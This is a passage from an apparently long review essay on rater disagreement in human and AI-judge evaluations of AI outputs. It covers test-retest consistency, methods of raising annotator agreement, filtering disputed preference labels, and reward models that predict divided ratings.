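Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated a diagnosis of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that aren't cancer, only 53 percent of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20 to 40 percent of their residual. But atypia is a borderline diagnosis, and the pathologists repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer 92 percent of the time. The ratio of pathologists' disagreement with themselves to their disagreement with each other is more informative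 than either rate alone. Different pathologists agreed on atypia 43 percent of the time, and so disagreed 57 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the same pathologist. Occasion noise therefore made up about 47/57, or 82 percent, of the disagreement between pathologists on atypia, and still about 73 percent on invasive cancer.

Researchers who work with text rarely test whether raters repeat their own labels. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers reporting such a test among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language research, and over half of those concerned machine translation. In the paper's experiment, 16 crowd workers labeled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, on tasks such as deciding whether a post was offensive. Earlier raters had often disagreed on these texts. Workers repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the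 time and matched another worker's 66.7 percent of the time, which makes occasion noise about 77 percent of the disagreement. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5 percent of labels, so a few careless workers can't explain the result.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to tell matters of opinion from ambiguous texts. They expected people judging a matter of opinion to disagree with each other but repeat their own verdicts, and people judging an ambiguous text to change their own verdicts as well. Only 14.5 percent of the texts showed the first pattern, and 36.5 percent showed the second. Two researchers then read the texts and tried to label them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed with each other on two of the four tasks, and their labels didn't predict which texts had stable verdicts. This is another reason to doubt causes that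 coders assign by reading disputed answers.

### Repeat ratings of AI text

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the test closest to an ordinary training comparison. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information they had supplied. After three days, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. That is lower than the 72 to 77 percent agreement between different people in OpenAI's projects, even though here the same person asked the question and judged the answers both times, with the same taste and background knowledge.

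The tie rule explains some of this. Participants had preferred one answer in all 75 pairs the first time, but when they returned they could call a pair a tie, which counted as a change. If they did so 18 percent of the time, the tie rate in the full data, dropping ties would raise their consistency to about 83 percent. Participants also repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (74 against 59 percent), although with so few pairs the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points.

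Even if occasion noise made up a large share of the variance, that wouldn't show that raters are careless. A rater who likes two answers almost equally may reasonably pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

Clinicians seem more likely to repeat their own grades when they have guidelines to check against. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers twice rated chatbots' advice on nerve pain from the lower back against clinical guidelines. Averaged over the six chatbots, kappa was 0.83 between a reviewer's two ratings and 0.73 between the reviewers. By this estimate, occasion noise accounts for roughly 60 percent of the disagreement between the reviewers, but with only nine questions per chatbot the true share could be very different.

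Repeat ratings of translations give even less sign of stable differences between raters. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people mark the errors in machine translations and then score each passage out of 100. When the same people repeated the task two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.40. Scores from two entirely different groups correlated at 0.48. People shouldn't match strangers better than they match themselves, so the group that repeated the task was probably noisier than the other one.

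The main counterexample is *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), in which three doctors compared AI-written clinical summaries and answers for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. They could choose either text, call the two equal or reject both. When they judged texts again two weeks later, they gave the same label about 83 percent of the time. But when they compared the factuality of a small medical model and GPT-4o, they agreed little with each other (the intraclass correlation was only 0.08).

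Much of that consistency may be habit, since a doctor who strongly favors certain labels will repeat many of them without having a settled view of any particular answer. The published coefficients for factuality imply that nearly half the variance came from doctors favoring different labels overall, as would happen if one called most pairs equal and another nearly always picked a winner. In HealthBench, such general tendencies accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance. The difference may come from the choice of labels, since HealthBench's physicians had no neutral option.

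A rater's consistency also varies with what they have to notice. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), one Italian and one German rater judged video descriptions for blind viewers, some written by people and some by AI models. Kappa between each rater's first and second ratings of overall quality was 0.72 and 0.80. It was fairly high for marking ungrammatical text (0.56 to 0.72), but only 0.04 for marking gaps in context. A rater who can't reliably find the same gap twice will also disagree with other raters about it, even if their tastes are the same.

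Averaging reduces this kind of inconsistency. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters graded about 25 human-written answers twice. Individual raters gave the same grade 48 to 76 percent of the time, but the grade based on the group's average stayed the same for 84 percent of answers. Averaging over a fixed group wouldn't remove its members' shared or lasting preferences, which would affect both rounds the same way.

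The table gathers the main results.

| Study | What people judged | Same rater twice | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better of two AI answers | 68% | – |
| Kocaman and colleagues | Better of two clinical texts | About 83% | Correlation 0.08 (factuality) |
| *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* | Advice against guidelines | Kappa 0.70–1.0 | Kappa 0.54–0.85 |
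| *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* | Overall quality | Kappa 0.72 and 0.80 | – |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Translation quality | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.48 |
| *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis* | Quality of human answers | 48–76% | – |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for short texts | 74% | 67% |

If occasion noise makes up 60 to 80 percent of disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, as it seems to among the back-pain reviewers and the crowd workers, a physician who graded the same case again would give the same verdict about 82 to 86 percent of the time. Pattern noise would then account for roughly 12 to 24 percent of the variance in grades, which allows for considerable differences in taste. If the physicians are more like the three doctors in the clinical comparisons, they would give the same verdict more often,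 and lasting differences would explain most of their disagreement. A few hundred repeated grades would be enough to distinguish these possibilities.

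## Attempts to raise agreement, and their effect on the labels

Researchers have raised agreement by letting raters talk to each other, hiring only the most consistent raters and asking narrower questions. Some of the gains are large, but few teams checked whether the labels also became more useful. Two studies compared more consistent verdicts with experts' judgments, and neither showed that the verdicts had become more accurate. Discarding disputed labels has often made the resulting models worse.

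### Discussing disagreements

In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed on about 80 percent of the easiest comparisons and about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed. They don't report how many comparisons they discussed or how they chose them, so those comparisons may have been unusual, and discussion may not explain the higher agreement.

For the wedding-dress post, summary A gets a detail wrong and summary B leaves out the bridal party. Two researchers who disagreed about which was better could have reached agreement in different ways. One might have missed the false detail and changed their choice when the other pointed it out, which corrects an error. Both might have noticed it and agreed that a small mistake matters less than a missing topic, which gives them a convention for later pairs. Or one might have given in because the other was more confident.

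These cases can produce the same agreement rate but have very different effects on the labels. Suppose each researcher was right 84 percent of the time before discussion, as the independent-error model implies for 73 percent agreement. If discussion raised agreement to 95 percent and every change corrected an error, accuracy would also rise to about 95 percent. If the more confident researcher always won but was right no more often than the other, accuracy would stay at 84 percent.

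To find out whether discussion settled a convention, corrected oversights or led people to defer, the researchers could judge some of the discussed pairs again, alone, a few weeks later, along with new pairs that nobody had discussed. A settled convention should raise agreement on the new pairs, while correcting an oversight in one summary shouldn't help much with the next. People who changed their verdicts out of deference should tend to return to their original ones, and it would also suggest deference if one person had yielded most often. The researchers could include summaries with planted mistakes to test whether discussion helps people catch errors.

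*Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) describes annotators settling a convention on a different task, marking the words in a text that name what someone measured. Agreement dipped in the third of five rounds, mainly because they disagreed on how many words to mark. After they resolved this, alpha rose above 0.67 in the fourth round and stayed there in the fifth. If each round used new texts, annotators simply deferring to others on old examples wouldn't explain this lasting gain. But there may be no correct number of words to mark, so the labels could have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

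### Hiring the most consistent workers

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether screening could produce reliable raters of summaries. They started with 200 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After training, each worker judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was faithful to the article. The researchers compared the answers with their own and kept the 26 workers who made almost no mistakes. They then invited these workers to score 40 more summaries on how well each captured the important content. The task took about an hour, and 12 workers finished it.

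Eight of the 12 screened workers completed the main task, scoring how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. The researchers gave the same task to 276 unscreened workers and to eight from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers. They also tried a statistical filter that estimates each unscreened worker's competence from the pattern of answers and drops the weakest. They compared each group's median scores with those of experts on a sample of questions.

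| Raters | Alpha | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened workers | 0.08 | – |
| Unscreened workers after the statistical filter | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Screened workers | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.83 |

Screening removed a lot of careless work. In the first round, 62 of the 200 workers failed a check that asked them to ignore the question and select a particular answer. Dropping people who worked too fast or did very few tasks barely changed alpha, so the test questions evidently caught something that those cruder checks missed.

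It is unknown whether the screened workers were also more correct. The 95 percent interval for their correlation with the experts runs from −0.61 to 0.65. That is about as wide as the usual formula gives for ten items, although the researchers sampled 50 questions. But the experts' scores can't have been mostly noise, because GPT-4 matched them well. The screened workers' scores also correlated significantly with those of the CloudResearch workers. This resembles the pattern in *SummEval* and in the project by Ziegler and colleagues, where non-experts seemed to share a standard that the experts or researchers didn't. The screening test checked answers against the researchers' own, but it used only three summaries, which is too few to teach or verify a standard.

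### Rewriting the question

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of AI answers to provocative questions, such as requests for help with a crime. At first, labelers judged each answer's safety and ranked the answers in a single pass. They disagreed with the researchers so much about what counts as harmless that a large part of the ranking data was unusable. The researchers then split the safety judgment into 14 yes-or-no questions, one for each type of harm, and moved the ranking to a second stage. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15 percent.

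Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent. The new questions probably account for only part of the increase. The researchers also answered the labelers' questions almost daily, rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and accepted later batches only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of a sample. Because the labeling company's reviewers had already checked the batches, the final rates don't measure how well individual labelers agreed.

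In the larger version of the dataset, labelers agreed 82 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62 percent on which of two answers was more helpful and 61 percent on which was more harmless. Corrected for chance, these figures are about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22, if the rankings contained few ties. Splitting up the safety question therefore did little to raise agreement on the rankings, which still required an overall judgment. The low rate for harmlessness is surprising, since the rules put every safe answer above every unsafe one.

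Some of the agreement on safety comes from rules that dictate the label in cases labelers might dispute. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what happened on January 6th, and the answer describes a presidential election in Ukraine. Labelers must mark this as safe because the mistake doesn't involve personal safety, law or morality. Two labelers who know the rule will agree, and their label is useful for filtering out dangerous answers, but it doesn't measure how good the answer is.

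In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-written instructions for a "critical failure", a fault serious enough to stop the user from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment skips the 30 days in which the other owners can offer to buy it. Agreement (alpha) was 0.273 in pilots and rose to 0.593 after the researchers revised the training and examples and asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

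But when raters also had to agree on where the failure was, alpha was only 0.307. For example, an AI-written recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker gives no cooking times and omits the preheating, so one rater could fail it for the first reason and another for the second. Such verdicts are good enough for counting how often a model fails, but they don't reliably identify what needs fixing.

*LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gain for comparisons. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 when raters chose the better of two responses, and 0.52 when they first checked both against an agreed list of tests. Without ties, these values correspond to about 52 and 76 percent agreement.

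The list may have raised agreement by leading raters to count passed tests instead of weighing the qualities for themselves. After checking the tests, raters chose the response that passed more of them 89 percent of the time. Two raters with the same tally who each followed it that often would agree on about 80 percent of pairs, even with no other reason to prefer the same response. That is more than enough to explain the increase. Whether the verdicts also improved depends on whether the tests covered what matters and deserved roughly equal weight.

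### A new screen

Better software seems like a safer way to raise agreement, since it needn't change the question raters are asked. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tried this in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* with six trained labelers who had been judging summaries for at least six months. The labelers helped design a new interface with more readable text and a highlighter. Clicking a word marked it everywhere in the article and the summaries, which was meant to make overlap easier to spot.

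Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one, on 500 documents each. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 documents with the new screen, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the drop. The task had also become harder. Labelers using the old screen picked the best of five summaries, while those using the new one ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the screen.

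All six labelers said the highlighter was useful, but one never used it. Only that labeler's average agreement with the others didn't fall (0.44 before and 0.46 after). This doesn't show that highlighting did harm, since the person who used it most had the smallest drop of the other five. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a new tool by asking employees whether they like it.

Software can also record signs that a decision was difficult. Gooding and colleagues found that agreement was related to how often labelers changed their top choice before submitting it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking and found that agreement was higher when annotators reread the text and lower when they spent a long time reading. Harder pairs may take longer to read, so making people rush wouldn't necessarily help. But a team could use these signals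 to identify pairs that need a second opinion.

### Dropping disputed labels

A team can also raise agreement after collecting labels by discarding those most likely to be disputed. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on their training data, and it generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

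Keeping pairs that raters disagree on makes sense if the errors are mostly random, since a reward model can average them out over thousands of labels. Pairs that are hard to judge may also be the most useful for training a model to make fine distinctions.

Discarding weak preferences is easier to justify for a test set than for training. After participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 59 percent of their slight preferences, the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. Chance affects a model's score less on such a test, but the score no longer shows whether the model can tell which of two answers is slightly better.

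In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested filtering more systematically, using pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data that more than one person had judged. In one pair, about dating a married man, all 22 votes went to the same summary, while in another, about a road trip, the votes split 11 to 11. The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement like that in the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs.

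The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate and improved fastest. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because a label on an 11–11 split is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with the experts' scores in *SummEval*. The table gives the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) for the most accurate version of each model, with a calculated average.

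| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The spread helped most with coherence and relevance, on which experts differ more, but it did much worse than the high-agreement set on consistency with the article. On average, the two sets tied, and random pairs did best. If the correlations compare the average scores of the 16 summarization models, as in *SummEval*, each has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so only the failure of the lowest-agreement set is clear.

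The researchers also used the reward models to train a small summarizer. The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels again gave the best results, but the measure was word overlap with human-written summaries, a crude test of quality. The results are a good reason not to train only on unanimous pairs, but they are weaker evidence for choosing a particular mix of agreement levels, because the random set did about as well and, as the researchers acknowledge, had a similar mix.

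*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for simulated movement. Fifty people compared each pair of clips of a two-legged figure trying to stand, walk or run. For standing and walking, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs. For running, the results were similar. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

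### Keeping the split

Developers can also keep the disagreement and train a reward model to predict it. If an ordinary reward model gives two answers equal scores, it can't show whether everyone finds them equally good or half the raters love one and half love the other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues address this with a model that predicts a distribution of scores:

1. For each answer, the model predicts an average score and a variance, which represents how much raters differ about that answer.
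2. For a pair of answers, these predictions give a bell curve for the difference between the two scores. During training, the curve is narrower for pairs that many raters called ties, because such raters probably judge both answers alike.
3. The researchers cut the curve into regions. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. The area of each region is the predicted share of raters who will give that verdict.
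4. Training adjusts the predictions to match the verdicts that raters actually gave, including those of the minority.
5. To flag divided pairs, the researchers look for a small gap between the averages combined with large spreads.

Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90 percent of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20 percent will call a tie, 23 percent will clearly prefer the first answer, 23 percent will clearly prefer the second, and the rest will slightly prefer one or the other. An ordinary reward model would treat the two cases identically.

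The models had to identify pairs on which raters had clearly preferred opposite answers. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random pair from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, against 0.458 for an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 scored 0.648, against 0.489 for the best ordinary model.

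That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. With a score of 0.615, the new model still gets nearly four in ten of these comparisons wrong. The score also has a standard error of about 0.04, because only about 55 of the 500 pairs in the MultiPref test are divided. Keeping the split hardly affected how well the model predicted individual raters' choices. Its accuracy was 66.4 percent on MultiPref and 68.4 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3 and 68.3 percent for the ordinary model.

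Even a weak detector can be useful for finding bad test questions. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a dispute over whether the model should comply or refuse, and the judge favored the complying answer every time. A developer could remove such prompts or set a policy for them. This may not work as well for summaries, where the source of a dispute is usually less obvious than a refusal.

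### Better labels or a narrower question

The cleanest before-and-after test used AI judges instead of people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models score texts using written guidelines, found the clauses the models disagreed on most, and had one of the five clarify them. As a control, they made the same kind of edits to an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance.

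On *SummEval*'s summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised alpha among the judges by 0.069, with a 95 percent interval from 0.046 to 0.092. The control edits produced almost none of this gain, so it evidently came from clarifying those particular clauses. But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change (the difference in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, the edits didn't raise agreement among the judges, and the judges' agreement with physicians may have fallen slightly.

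One explanation is that the new wording gave the judges a shared interpretation that the experts had never used. That doesn't make the interpretation wrong, because the experts scored the summaries under the original guidelines and might have scored them differently under the new ones. The judges' higher agreement doesn't show whether the new interpretation is better.

Changing the criteria can change the results even when people do the rating. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), human ratings of one set of essays produced different rankings by overall score and by separate criteria, with a tau of only 0.656 between them. Ignoring ties, about one in six pairs of essays changed order.

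*RubricBench* (2026) found that people comparing answers picked the one labeled better in the benchmark 92 percent of the time when they used human-written criteria, but only 61 percent of the time when they used criteria written by an AI model. The 92 percent may be inflated, since the human criteria and the benchmark's labels probably reflect similar judgments. Still, written criteria don't guarantee good verdicts, and people who carefully follow bad criteria could agree with each other on the wrong answer.

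Higher agreement is good evidence of better labels when the question has an answer and the change helps people find it. In the clause-by-clause checks by Krishna and colleagues, for example, raters also did well on errors the researchers planted. If a change instead sets which qualities count, agreement will rise whether or not that choice was sensible. Such a change may suit a developer who wants to train a model to follow the developer's own standard. It is unsuitable when the goal is to learn what readers prefer, because the new rule hides the differences between readers that the labels were supposed to measure.
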